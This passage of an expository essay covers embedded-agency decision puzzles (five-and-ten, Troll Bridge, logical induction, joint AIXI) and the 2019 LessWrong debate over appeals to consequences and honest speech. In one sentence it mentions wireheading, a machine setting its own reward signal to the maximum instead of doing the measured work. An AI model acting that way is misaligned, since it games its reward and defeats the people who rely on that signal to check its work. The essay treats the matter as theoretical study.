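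This blocks the argument at the step where the agent takes the 5. To reach that step, the agent would have to show that it won't first find a proof that it won't take the 10. It could show this if it could prove that its own reasoning is consistent, but Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The rule also makes the agent conform to the weak thesis about self-prediction, which says that someone who is still choosing can't be certain what she will choose.

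The drawback of this rule is that an agent following it would step off a cliff if it proved that it wouldn't. The agent will never prove this if its reasoning is consistent, but a single bad axiom could make the proof possible.

Another repair is to have the agent search for short proofs first and act on the first comparison it proves, whichever option that favours. In a universe of two or three lines, there is a very short proof that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10, so the agent takes the 10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If the universe computes the payment in a roundabout way that always gives the same result, the correct proof has to follow the whole calculation while the spurious one skips it, so the agent finds the spurious proof first and takes the 5.

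The third repair is *forced exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes an option at random. If it takes the 5 once in a hundred times, it gets 9.95 on average instead of 10, a small loss for learning what each option yields. This works only if the agent faces the choice many times and can't predict when it will explore. If it could predict this, it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the rest.

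An agent can be unsure what it will do and still misjudge its options. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, and many other things would go wrong. Because the probability of going right is above zero, the agent can work out what to expect if it does, and it expects a disaster. If it goes left for this reason, it does so without having learned anything about the right-hand path.

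Exploration can also give the wrong answer when other people react to what the agent usually does. In another of their examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. If it steals only when a random number tells it to, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may forgive it as a freak event, so the agent gains by stealing. If it learns from this to steal habitually, the interviewer will see the habit in its program and hire someone else. The harbour master's single exaggeration was misleading in the same way, because its good results depended on his usually being honest.

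### The troll under the bridge

In 2019, Demski set out a harder test for these repairs, the Troll Bridge problem. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's reasoning is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction. The reasoning is in fact consistent, so the agent could cross safely.

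Suppose the agent crosses only if it proves that crossing is worth 10. Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge".

1. Suppose the agent can prove T.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. Then it must also have proved that crossing is worth 10.
3. From these two proofs it can prove that it doesn't cross, since crossing can't be worth both −10 and 10.
4. But it does cross, and by tracing its own program it can prove this too.
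5. So its reasoning is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
6. So if T is provable, T is true.

The agent can prove T by Löb's theorem, so it doesn't cross. This makes T true, just as not taking the 10 made S true.

Defying proofs doesn't help here. An agent with that rule might also cross because it had proved that it wouldn't, but then its reasoning would be inconsistent again and the troll would still blow up the bridge, so the argument still holds. Looking for short proofs first doesn't help either. A genuine proof that crossing is safe would have to show that the agent's reasoning is consistent, which the agent can't prove, so it has no shorter proof to find. Forced exploration fails against a slightly different troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. If the agent starts out wary, it crosses only when it explores, sees the bridge blow up every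 time, and never learns that it could have crossed safely on purpose.

The agent can't rule out being inconsistent, which could justify some caution. But a cautious agent would treat an explosion as possible and weigh its chance against the 10 points. This agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, although it has no evidence of any fault in its reasoning. It treats crossing as a sign that its reasoning is faulty, much as the other agent treated the right-hand path.

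### Supposing the impossible

People don't have this trouble with $5 and $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that a woman who knows she will take the $10 may believe that something absurd would have to be true for her to take the $5, such as that she had gone blind. She still knows that the $5 is worth less, and takes the $10. She would be in the agent's position only if her absurd belief were about taking the $10.

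If a program with fixed inputs returns 5, supposing that it returns 10 is supposing something impossible, like 17 times 24 being 400. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) calls such suppositions *counterpossibles* and discusses two attempts to make sense of them, one using diagrams of what influences what and the other using proof search. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a successor to the theory of 2010. Under the successor, an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer. This is also a counterpossible, so the theory needs a way to tell good answers from spurious ones.

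In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), Demski proposed a test for such answers. Suppose a perfect predictor called Omega can offer Sandy a bet on a very distant digit of π, at odds that favour her. Omega can't make her pay, so it offers the bet only if it predicts that she would pay after losing. If she loses, she can prove, once the digit has been calculated, that she could never have won. If she then gives no weight to the impossible case in which she won, she sees no point in paying, so Omega never offers her the bet.

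Sandy would therefore like to become someone who keeps giving weight to that case. Demski concluded that an agent should reason about impossible cases in the way it would choose to adopt if it did not already reason that way. He called the argument informal and raised an objection. Omega already needs some method of judging what Sandy would do, and that method may simply impose its own answer on her. He thought a more general argument could meet this objection. The older difficulty from Kavka's puzzle also applies, because Sandy has an excellent reason to become a person who pays but gets nothing for paying when the time comes.

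### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant treat these puzzles as part of a wider problem. Like Wyeth and Hutter, they compare the agent of standard theory to someone playing a video game. They contrast this player with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change, with no sharp line between her and the rest of it. She is smaller than the world, is made of the same kinds of parts, and can think about and alter herself.

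Emmy can't have a complete model of her world, because it would have to include a complete model of her, which would be only a part of her and yet as big as she is. This is a serious problem for the usual theory of learning, in which a reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and crosses off those that conflict with what she sees. If the true world is not on the list, she can still make decent predictions, but her beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and her estimates of anything she can't observe directly may be badly wrong.

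An agent inside the world can't describe some things accurately even in outline. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. No map of the road can be accurate, because the map is part of the world it describes and affects what gets built. For the same reason, no credence suited Alice when her boss promoted only people who doubted that he would promote them.

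Demski and Garrabrant say they understand very well how an outsider like AIXI makes choices, and would like to understand Emmy equally well. They use the choice between $5 and $10 to show that we can't yet say what an agent is doing when it works out the consequences of its acts, even when it knows everything about its world. They don't expect intelligent machines to get this choice wrong.

### A market in mathematical statements

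Savage's ideal person knows every digit of π, but a real reasoner is unsure about sums she hasn't done. Garrabrant and several colleagues had already dealt with this part of the problem in 2016. Their theory of *logical induction* describes how such a reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities as she calculates.

They picture her beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price in dollars is the probability she gives it. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell according to any pattern they can spot reasonably quickly. Her beliefs count as rational if no trader can make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner who meets this condition is a *logical inductor*.

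Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists and that its prices have many desirable properties. The price of a provable statement rises towards $1. If a digit of π is too far along to calculate in time, and the digits show no usable pattern, the price of "this digit is 7" settles near 10 cents. A logical inductor also learns what its own prices are and roughly what they will be.

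It can handle sentences about its own beliefs. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1, so traders buy. If the price is 60 cents, it is false and a share is worth nothing, so they sell. Over a long series of such statements, the price settles very close to 50 cents, and traders can't reliably predict whether the exact price will be above or below that. Alice could do the same with her boss. Her credence would still be off by a half every time, but she would have no systematic way to improve it.

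These results concern the long run, and the method in the proof simulates more and more traders, which makes it far too slow to be practical. The method also doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose a trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the 10. If the agent believes this and takes the 5, the bet is in effect void, and the trader loses nothing, however absurd the bet was. Garrabrant showed that an agent relying on a logical inductor may keep taking the 5 forever, depending on the order in which the inductor considers the traders.

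### Where probability applies

In 2018 Garrabrant suggested that the trouble comes from applying probabilities to the wrong facts. He sorted facts by how they relate to a person's own reasoning. Some facts affect her reasoning, and she observes these. Others depend on her reasoning, and in that sense she controls them, whether or not she wants to. The rest do neither, and he proposed that probability in the ordinary sense applies only to them.

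Garrabrant argues that the usual defences of probability assume that facts don't depend on what anyone believes about them. Joyce's proof makes this assumption, which is why Alice's case was a problem for it. Spohn had reached a similar conclusion about a person's own options, but Garrabrant's proposal covers everything that depends on that person's reasoning, including what a good predictor has put in box B.

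This explains why so many of these puzzles are hard to solve by calculation, but it leaves two problems. First, most facts depend only partly on a person's reasoning. Whether a friend enjoys a dinner, for example, depends on his mood as well as on what the cook decides to make. Garrabrant suggested dividing such facts into a part the person affects and a part the person doesn't, but he was unsure whether this is always possible. Second, the proposal offers no replacement for probability when the person does affect a fact, and someone choosing an act needs some view of what it will lead to.

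### Universes that include the agent

Since 2025 several researchers have tried to turn these ideas into definitions and theorems. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), for example, defines an embedded agent as a computation that its environment carries out.

Wyeth and Hutter took the most direct route and removed AIXI's special treatment of its own actions. Ordinary AIXI predicts only its perceptions and treats its actions as coming from outside. Their *joint AIXI* predicts actions and perceptions as one sequence, as if a single program had produced both. Many people had assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

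Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent presses one of two buttons and then sees which one it pressed. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly. They proved that for some sequence of button presses, joint AIXI's predictions never become reliably right. The overall probability it gives to what it actually sees shrinks towards zero. No program could produce such a sequence, so none of joint AIXI's hypotheses correctly explains the presses, and this makes its predictions of what follows them unreliable.

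A small change removes this problem, which is to rescale joint AIXI's probabilities so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, with this change, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any environment that involves no chance, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they have no proof either way. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the bad button sequences itself, so its failure may never happen in practice.

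Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study a similar agent among other agents. It has beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which includes the agent itself and everything around it. Whatever the agent does is therefore evidence about which universe it is in:

new weight of a universe = old weight × probability that universe gave to the act ÷ average probability of the act

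Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other 0. The agent thinks there is an even chance that it is in a universe where both cooperate or in one where both defect. An agent that learned nothing from its own act would calculate:

> Cooperate: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5
>
> Defect: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3

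But for the embedded agent, cooperating rules out the universe where both defect, and defecting rules out the one where both cooperate. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues chose partly because it allows such cooperation. A causal theorist would object that the copy's choice doesn't depend on the agent's, and the mathematics doesn't settle the dispute.

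Their main result on learning is that if the agent starts by giving some weight to the universe it is actually in, its predictions of both its own actions and its perceptions will, with probability one, come to match the truth. This condition is hard to meet because the actual universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on its starting weights. If that universe is missing from the list of universes the agent considers, adding it may change how the agent behaves, and therefore which universe it is in. As with Lipman's list of ways of deciding, the solution is a fixed point, a list that already includes universes containing agents that use that same list.

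Meulemans and colleagues prove that such lists exist. One of their constructions uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Wyeth and Hutter report that a computer could approximate some reflective oracles more and more closely, but they consider it a serious limitation that an agent of this kind has unlimited computing power. Although the agent is inside its universe, it would never have to decide whether a calculation was worth the time, and the theory doesn't explain how an agent with limited time should decide.

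The result is also of limited help with the five-and-ten problem. It guarantees accurate predictions about what actually happens, including what follows the acts the agent takes, but not about what would follow acts it never takes. To keep those predictions from being undefined, Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every possible sequence of events a nonzero probability. They note that it can do so by including, among the universes it considers possible, one in which everything happens at random. But this only ensures that the agent has some expectation about what would happen if it took the 10. If it expects nothing good, it can take the 5 for ever, correctly predicting each time that it will take the 5 and get 5.

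Meulemans and colleagues prove only that their agents approach a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. They need further conditions to show that the agents approach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines the smallest model that predicts an agent and its environment together, by treating two histories as the same whenever they lead to the same predictions about all later actions and observations. A model of the environment alone takes the agent's action as an input, so one can enter a different action and see what follows. The joint model illustrates the remaining difficulty, because it predicts the action instead of taking it as an input. It can perfectly describe an agent that always takes the 5 without containing any information about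 what the 10 would have paid.

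## The 2019 dispute over appeals to consequences

Like the agent that always takes the $5, people can keep a belief from being corrected, for example by objecting when anyone mentions evidence against it. In July 2019 Jessica Taylor published a dialogue on LessWrong about how this happens. It started an argument that soon extended from speech to the meanings of words and the design of minds.

### A charity for drowning puppies

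Carter and Quinn are talking in a town square. A charity called People Against Drowning Puppies says that it saved 2,170 puppies last year and spent $1.2 million, or about $553 per puppy. Carter has talked to former employees and calculates that it really saved 138, at about $8,700 each. Quinn tells him that it is bad to say this, whether or not it is true.

Carter calls this a fallacy. Quinn answers that he isn't calling the figure false, only giving a reason not to mention it, and Carter, who is broadly a consequentialist, has to admit that harm can be such a reason. So he asks Quinn to show the harm. Quinn argues:

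1. The charity is a good one, so people should give it money.
2. If they hear that it saved only 138 puppies, they will give it less.
3. So Carter's statement will cause more puppies to drown.

Carter disputes the first step, since the charity seems to have exaggerated its results nearly sixteenfold. Quinn objects that saying so does harm, as he has already argued. But that argument relied on the first step, so he is using its conclusion to protect its premise. When Carter calls the charity dishonest, Quinn says that such accusations are uncivil and will lead to a war of words. Carter would have to refute that too before returning to the charity's results.

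The harm depends on whether the figure is true, although Quinn says it doesn't. Suppose Carter's remark costs the charity $100,000, and half of that money goes to another charity that saves a puppy for every $2,500.

> If the charity saves a puppy for $553: 181 fewer saved there, 20 more saved elsewhere
>
> If it saves a puppy for $8,700: 11.5 fewer saved there, 20 more saved elsewhere

Carter's remark does a lot of harm if he is wrong and some good if he is right. Quinn fairly asks how Carter knows where the money would go, and Carter can only guess. But Quinn can't estimate the harm without first considering Carter's figure, which Quinn is trying to avoid.

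Carter's last argument is about people who lie for good causes. If everyone were as willing to lie this way as Quinn, newspapers and history books would be full of convenient stories, and Quinn would have learned many of his own beliefs from them. He would then have little reason to trust the beliefs he uses to judge when a lie does good.

### What the rule forbids

Carter and Quinn end by agreeing that people should weigh consequences when they decide how a discussion will be run, and privately before they speak. Nobody has to say every true thing they know, but people should not cite the harm of saying something when arguing about whether it is true. A group might decide, for example, that nobody may discuss a member's sex life without permission, because such a rule does good overall. A member who objects to some gossip can then cite the rule without having to prove that this particular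 gossip does harm.

The rule resembles rule consequentialism, and also Scanlon's later view of free speech.

In the dialogue, Carter wants to "outlaw" appeals to consequences, and one reader took this to mean that nobody could mention harm at all. Taylor explained in the comments that she meant "outlaw" in the sense that chess outlaws pocketing the opponent's king. A player can do this as a joke, but it doesn't win the game. Someone who says "that's a harmful thing to say" is changing the subject, which is fine if everyone agrees to change it. Taylor worried about listeners who count the remark as a point against the claim, because then whoever is best at making others look wicked will win.

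The reader still saw no need for a special rule. When someone objects that a remark does harm, the reader argued, the speaker and onlookers can ask whether this changes the balance of harms and benefits, and whether debating it is worth the time. If some listeners mistake the objection for evidence, someone can teach them not to. The reader added that it may be too late to raise the harm afterwards. Taylor replied that this would make it far too easy to silence people.

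The reader's proposal applies the value of computation to a debate. It works if objections are quick to assess, but Quinn's are not, because he can make one in ten seconds that Carter may need ten minutes to answer. Teaching people to recognize the fallacy would help only partly, because it is harder to spot when disguised. However, if Carter were about to read out the name of a frightened former employee, Quinn should interrupt him immediately, whether or not there was a rule about it.

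### Kaufman's vaccine study

Jeff Kaufman thought the puppies were a bad example. In *Appeals to Consequences*, he argued that Carter's statement clearly does good, because a culture of checking whether charities work matters far more than what one charity raises this year. In his view, readers side with Carter for this reason and may wrongly conclude that appeals to consequences are always as weak as Quinn's.

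Kaufman's own Carter is a researcher who runs a small study of a new infant vaccine and finds more autism among the children who received it. There is already a false and harmful belief that vaccines cause autism. Kaufman lists three ways this could go:

- Other researchers confirm the result, and the vaccine is abandoned.
- They fail to confirm it, and find a mistake in one of the studies or a need for more data.
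- Newspapers announce that scientists finally admit vaccines cause autism, parents refuse unrelated vaccines, and people die of measles.

To allow for the first two and avoid the third, Carter should tell the regulator, other researchers and anyone who might fund a larger study, but not the newspapers. More generally, Kaufman thought people should talk freely with friends and colleagues, who share enough background to understand them, and more carefully to a large audience. Between these two cases, he thought most people could say whatever they liked in a public post as long as they made it "sufficiently verbose, boring, or informal".

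Taylor replied that she had never asked people to tell everybody everything, but she insisted that Carter treat the study as evidence about the vaccine before he considered the effects of publishing it. Suppose he had thought there was 1 chance in 1,000 that the vaccine causes autism, and his result is 20 times as likely if it does as it would be if it doesn't. He should then raise his estimate to about 2%.

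> 0.001 × 20 ÷ (0.001 × 20 + 0.999 × 1) = about 0.02

He should still think the result is probably a fluke. But a 2 per cent chance of harming infants may justify a larger study, whereas a chance of 1 in 1,000 might not have. Taylor and Kaufman would therefore give him much the same advice. They would both disagree with someone who ignored the result because the public might misread it.

Kaufman's advice requires colleagues who can check the result in private. One commenter argued more generally that people need private places to work out which policies to support, because others take public remarks out of context and use them in attacks. Zack Davis, another writer on the forum, answered that private thinking depends on public information. Friends who meet to choose a policy rely mostly on what they have read. If writers were afraid to include anything that somebody might take the wrong way,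 the friends will start from a skewed record, however frank they are with each other.

Another commenter gave an example from their own behaviour. They believed that advanced AI would make stopping global warming less valuable than people think, but were willing never to say so, because many listeners would respond by rejecting the idea of advanced AI. Somebody replied that this was marketing, since the same method would sell Coke to people loyal to Pepsi. Anyone who relied on this commenter for advice about climate policy would be missing something the commenter considered important, without being able to tell, though "marketing" seems a harsh word for silence on a single point.

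### Who has to prevent the harm?

One commenter objected that the rule against appeals to consequences can itself be justified only by its consequences. If following it usually did more harm than good, it would be a bad rule. On this view, Quinn does nothing wrong by wanting to predict consequences, but he predicts them badly. The commenter still favoured truth-telling, and wanted stronger evidence of good effects before withholding a fact than before stating it, and even stronger evidence before lying.

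Quinn predicts badly because he counts only one effect. But telling him to predict better isn't enough, because he would have to consider Carter's figures to do so. A rule against his objection gets the figures discussed even if he never notices the circularity. Taylor's dialogue allows for this consequentialist defence of the rule.

In a related thread, two people argued about how much of the harm a truthful speaker has to prevent. One pointed out that words hurt people whether or not the speaker accepts responsibility. Visitors to a public website have not agreed to put up with insults for the sake of accuracy, and bullies will take advantage of a site that excuses everything except falsehood. The other accepted that people should keep quiet when a true statement would do more harm than good. But when it would do more good, he thought the speaker should soften the harm if that is easy and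 otherwise say it anyway.

Suppose a statement does 10 points of good and 4 of harm, and the speaker could remove 3 points of the harm by rewording it less clearly. He should reword it if the loss of clarity removes only 1 point of the good, but not if it removes 5. Both people could accept this arithmetic. They mainly disagreed about who should have to do it, and whether a moderator who got a different answer could punish the speaker. The second person also denied that a loss of reputation is always a harm to be prevented. For example, people usually should think less of a charity when someone shows that it has been lying.

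### Veganism at the club

*Appeal to Consequence, Value Tensions, And Robust Organizations* agrees with Taylor that it is almost never worth lying or withholding information to get a particular thing. It discusses a harder case, in which a group's commitment to truth conflicts with something else the group needs.

John often argues at his discussion club that everyone should be vegan. Jill, who runs the club, asks him to do it less because members are tired of the topic and she is afraid that they will split over it. She doesn't think his arguments are false or off topic. John accuses her of appealing to consequences. Jill answers that she isn't using the consequences to show that he's wrong about veganism.

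John then worries that members will be able to silence anything they dislike, or that Jill will decide alone. Jill offers three safeguards: the club records conversations like theirs for every member to hear, anyone may hold her to the same standards, and she will propose any change to the club's values openly. John suggests a fixed list of topics that people may ask others to drop. Jill says that a troublemaker could always find a divisive topic that the list doesn't cover. They settle on the general principle that people choosing what to talk about should give other members' needs the same weight as their own. There will also be a side room where people can say anything they like.

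Commenters doubted that the principle would work. One pointed out that John may not be serving his own needs at all. If he thinks the club's other aims depend on getting this question right, he is speaking for everyone's sake. The commenter compared him to someone building a website with others, who should keep warning them about clutter until one side persuades the other. Another commenter asked what would happen if Jill accused a member of putting her own needs first and the member replied that she had already taken everyone's needs into account. The post's defender answered that the two would talk until each could state the other's view, and then Jill would decide, with the recording serving as a precedent. If the member still disagreed, the defender said, what happened next would depend on the circumstances.

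Recordings let members hear what Jill said to John, but don't show why she spoke to him and left other people alone. Members could check this only by counting, for example, how often she had the same talk with members who defend eating meat. The side room has fewer problems. It places no burden on the tired members, and John can still argue with anyone who wants to listen, though probably not with those he most wants to convince.

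### Defining words by their effects

Later in 2019 the argument moved on to definitions. The blogger Scott Alexander had proposed keeping the word "lie" for statements that the speaker knows to be false. He argued that people would accuse each other of lying much more often if the word also covered self-deception. Someone who would listen if told he was biased would get angry at being called a liar and stop listening.

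Davis replied that this was an appeal to consequences too. In his example, someone asks him to define lying so that Elijah isn't a liar, because otherwise Elijah will be upset. Davis agreed that Elijah's being upset might be a reason not to call him a liar to his face. But if Elijah misleads people who trust him, he will go on misleading them whatever the word means.

Alexander answered that arguments from consequences are often good. If someone wants to build a house on a cliff, we can object that it may fall down. He argued that people make language, just as they make programming languages. The designer of a programming language might decide not to require a semicolon at the end of every line because programmers will forget it and their programs will crash. When the facts don't determine what a word should mean, only the effects of each choice can settle it. Another commenter gave the example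 of an American who wants what he calls chips and asks his British friend for crisps.

Taylor, who preferred the wider meaning of "lie", also argued from consequences. She said that if we blame only conscious deceit, people who are good at fooling themselves will be free to deceive everyone else. Her example was a salesman who has enough information to know that a medicine doesn't work, but is not conscious of this while he sells it. Courts ask whether such a salesman knew or should have known that the medicine didn't work, so they can punish him without deciding whether he lied. This seems a better way to get the effects Taylor wanted than widening the meaning of "lie".

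The commenters then looked for a clearer case. One suggested "crime", since people reasonably say that lying is bad but making it a crime would be worse. Another pointed out that a legislature can make something a crime by declaring it one, but can't make a thing safe that way. So a third proposed "danger". Everything is dangerous to some degree, and no natural gap separates the dangerous things from the rest, so where we start using the word seems to depend on the consequences of using it.

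Davis agreed that the facts don't determine the cut-off. But he didn't think people should refuse to call something a danger because the word would frighten them. Their fear might be a reason not to tell them about the danger. But if people change the word instead, they can no longer describe the danger, even to themselves. He compared this to *wireheading*, in which a machine sets its own reward signal to the maximum instead of doing the work the signal was supposed to measure.

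Davis returned to the question in a later essay, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*. It distinguishes caring about how well a model predicts certain facts from caring about features of the model itself. People with different interests will want to predict different facts, so a nurse and an accountant may sort the same chemicals differently, but neither has a reason to sort them badly. In his calculations for the essay, done by January 2021, Davis measured the average squared error of guessing a thing's value from what is known about its group.

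Suppose a factory uses four chemicals, rated 1, 2, 8 and 9 for danger on a scale of 10. If "dangerous" covers the last two, a worker will guess 8.5 for a chemical called dangerous and 1.5 for any other, and she will never be off by more than 0.5. Now suppose the managers stop calling the worst chemical dangerous because the workers hate handling it.

> "Dangerous" means 8 and 9: average squared error 0.25
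>
> "Dangerous" means 8 only: average squared error 9.5

In the second case she knows about the change, so she guesses 4 for anything not called dangerous. A worker who doesn't know will guess 1.5 for the chemical whose danger is 9, and may leave her gloves off.

The managers' new meaning would not keep anyone calm for long either. According to *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, people learn what words mean by associating them with things, as a child learns "dog" from someone who keeps pointing at dogs. Workers who see burns from chemicals that nobody called dangerous will learn not to assume a chemical is safe because the word is missing, just as the skippers learned to discount "a storm is coming".

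Davis's distinction does permit some concern about fear. People might want a word for dangers they can do something about, which would exclude an asteroid that nobody can deflect. They would choose this meaning because worrying about the asteroid is pointless, but the word would still group things by facts about them. The semicolon is acceptable for a similar reason, because a programming language is meant to be easy to use, and Davis said he wanted to allow such arguments.

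### A mind that edits its own map

The commenter who had proposed "danger" asked why people couldn't weigh both considerations. Accuracy would usually win, but in extreme cases the harm of using a word might be great enough to justify avoiding it. Someone else answered that a mind designed to allow this could no longer plan:

1. A planner uses her beliefs to predict what each act will lead to.
2. This works because she holds those beliefs on the evidence.
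3. If she may also adopt a belief because holding it does good, she can't tell which of her beliefs rest on evidence.
4. So she can't rely on any of them when she plans.

The fourth step goes too far, because a mostly accurate map is still useful. But a few edits do more damage than one might expect. Suppose a woman has edited 5 of her 100 beliefs and can't tell which. If a plan relies on 10 beliefs picked at random, the chance that none of them was edited is only about 58 per cent.

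The person making this argument compared an edited belief to a procedure in a computer program that has been altered so that it no longer matches its description. The program may run faster, but programmers can no longer reason about the parts that use that procedure. The first commenter replied that descriptions are often compromises between simplicity and speed, and that a programmer can change the description too, check that nothing else breaks, and count this work among the drawbacks. The person making the argument answered that the description in this case is "beliefs match the world as well as they can", and everything else in the mind depends on it. A mind could mark some beliefs as held for other reasons, but it would then need rules about whether to use them in planning, and would no longer have the accurate versions available.

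Marking a belief would also tend to defeat the purpose of holding it. If a man believes that his brother forgave him but has labelled that belief "for comfort only", it probably won't help him sleep much better. And although the planner can in principle weigh the harms of editing her beliefs, she has to use her other beliefs to do so. If she has edited those as well, she may badly underestimate the harm of the next edit, as Quinn does when he relies on the charity's reputation to decide whether anyone should question it.

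Davis similarly replied that one needs accurate beliefs to work out which acts have the best consequences. He thought it simpler to build the most accurate model one can and then use it to choose than to count the consequences of the thinking itself as well. The simpler theory suits decision-determined problems, in which the outcome does not depend on how the agent reasons. A commenter on Taylor's dialogue had made much the same point about a world where robots scan people's brains and punish them for thinking about elephants. A theory of rational thought for that world would be more complicated than an ordinary one, and an odd place for students to begin.

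But Davis conceded that a theory that ignores the effects of thinking can't be complete, because "the map is part of the territory". He said he objected to people who were "trying to get away with choosing to be biased", not to those doing sophisticated work on embedded agency. The other commenter asked for examples to help tell the two groups apart, and Davis promised to make his intuitions more rigorous in a future post.

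His concession matters for people like Alice, whose boss reacts to what she believes. For them, the simpler theory leaves out something that affects the result, and its simplicity doesn't make up for that. But the concession doesn't help Quinn. The harm he fears would come from Carter saying the figure aloud, and Quinn could believe the figure himself and still ask Carter to keep quiet. Similarly, Elijah's anger depends on what Davis calls him, not on what Davis thinks. Most of the cases in the dispute therefore require only the distinction between believing something and saying it, not a theory of embedded agents.

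### Ten people and one map

Davis also made an argument about groups. Suppose ten people are working together on a map, a language or a computer program, which works better the more closely it matches the world. Each person can gain 3 points for themselves by making it less accurate, but each time someone does this, all ten lose 1 point each.

> One person distorts the map: she gets 3 − 1 = 2, and the others get −1 each
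>
> Everyone distorts it: 3 − 10 = −7 each

Whatever the others do, each person is 2 points better off if she distorts the map. But if they all reason this way, each ends up at −7 instead of the 0 they would each get if no one distorted it.

Davis thought such a group would find it natural to agree on accuracy, because everyone has some use for the truth, while each person would like a different distortion. He called accuracy a *focal point*, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The other commenter replied that if people want different things, appeals to consequences will usually fail to persuade anyone, so there is no need to refuse to hear them. In the rare cases where everyone's interests agree, the commenter argued, people should be free to act on those interests.

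This is a good reply about distortions that someone proposes openly. The ten could all vote for a distortion that gave each of them 2 points and took away 1. But the game is about distortions that people make without asking. An agreement to be accurate doesn't stop these either, because each person can still gain 2 points by breaking it. The group would also need to catch people who break it and take more than 2 points from them, or to have members who care about each other.

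A person who cared about all ten would compare a gain of 3 with a loss of 10 and leave the map alone. But an unselfish person can still do harm if she predicts badly. Suppose all ten are unselfish, but each believes her distortion will bring the group 12 points when it will really bring 3. Since 12 is more than 10, they all distort the map. Each distortion leaves the group 7 points worse off, so together they lose 70 points, or 7 per person, exactly as ten selfish people would. Quinn, who only wants to save puppies, makes this kind of mistake.

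In September, Taylor (2019) argued in *Truth-telling is aggression in zero-sum frames* that telling the truth looks like an attack to people who assume that one side's gain must be another's loss. Others see it as adding to a common stock of information, which helps nearly everyone. She thought that people often manage to switch to the second view in natural emergencies, but that these are rare. Both views fit the shared map, because when someone undoes a single distortion, the person who made it loses 2 points and the other nine gain 1 each.

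Even a group that wants accuracy will find it hard to say what counts as a distortion. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out that nobody speaks purely to inform. People who say only true things still tend to share what makes them look good rather than their most embarrassing secrets. A group can forbid false statements fairly easily, but it can hardly stop tact or vanity from influencing which true things people say.

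### Saying less than one thinks

By 2026 the argument was mainly about people who say only what they believe, but choose what to say for its effect on public opinion. Critics of this practice focused on how hard such effects are to predict, as the critic of Taylor's rule had done. A speaker who gives a weaker version of her view now, so that people will accept the full version in three years, has to predict how her audience will react, how opponents will react to that, and how everyone else will respond to the quarrel. If she gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, she will get all three right only 34 per cent of the time. She may never find out that she was wrong, because she can always say that her strategy needs more time. People also remember only the few strategies that succeed.

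One example was the slogan "Defund the Police", which became prominent in the United States in 2020. According to the critics, activists expected an extreme demand to make moderate reforms look reasonable. Instead, opponents attached the slogan to moderate politicians who had never supported it, and the association hurt the reforms. In another example, some people worried about AI spent years avoiding plain talk of human extinction for fear of sounding alarmist. The public later became interested because of the technology, and by then these people had little practice in saying what they thought. The critic who gave this example admitted that the criticism was easy to make in hindsight, and that the patient work of building credibility seemed to have helped.

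A defender of the activists could reply that many of them meant what they said. An activist who wants to abolish police budgets would be misleading people by calling for modest reform. One commenter suggested that people's view of a slogan as honest or manipulative often depends on whether they agree with it, and that it is usually better to argue about the policy.

Other critics complained that writers mislead readers by leaving out their real reasons. The journalist Kelsey Piper said that she deeply regretted not telling her readers sooner what she had told her family about Covid. The policy analyst Dean Ball said in an interview that he had originally wanted to defend open-source AI because he worried that a few companies would become too powerful. In public he had talked more about innovation and the spread of the technology, because those arguments made sense to people at the time. He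 believed these arguments too, so he said nothing false. But a reader who refuted them might have expected him to change his mind, even though he would still have had his main reason.

The critics proposed that writers tell readers what they are doing. For example, a reporter can give the official advice on a disease and add that she is more worried than the advice suggests, for reasons she can't fully defend. This also answers one of Ball's reasons for reticence. He said he would bet his own money on his expectations about AI, but needed much more confidence before recommending policies that affect many people. That is a good reason not to recommend a law, but he could still tell readers what he expects and that he isn't sure enough to base a law on it.

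## Inquiry and private thought since 2020

Quinn asked Carter not to repeat a figure in public. He could also have asked Carter not to look into the charity, or even not to think badly of it. Two philosophers have recently taken opposite views of requests like these. David Thorstad, who also wrote about the regress of deciding, holds that looking into something is an activity like any other, and is right if nothing else would do more good. George Sher holds that nothing a person merely thinks is morally wrong.

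### Counting windows

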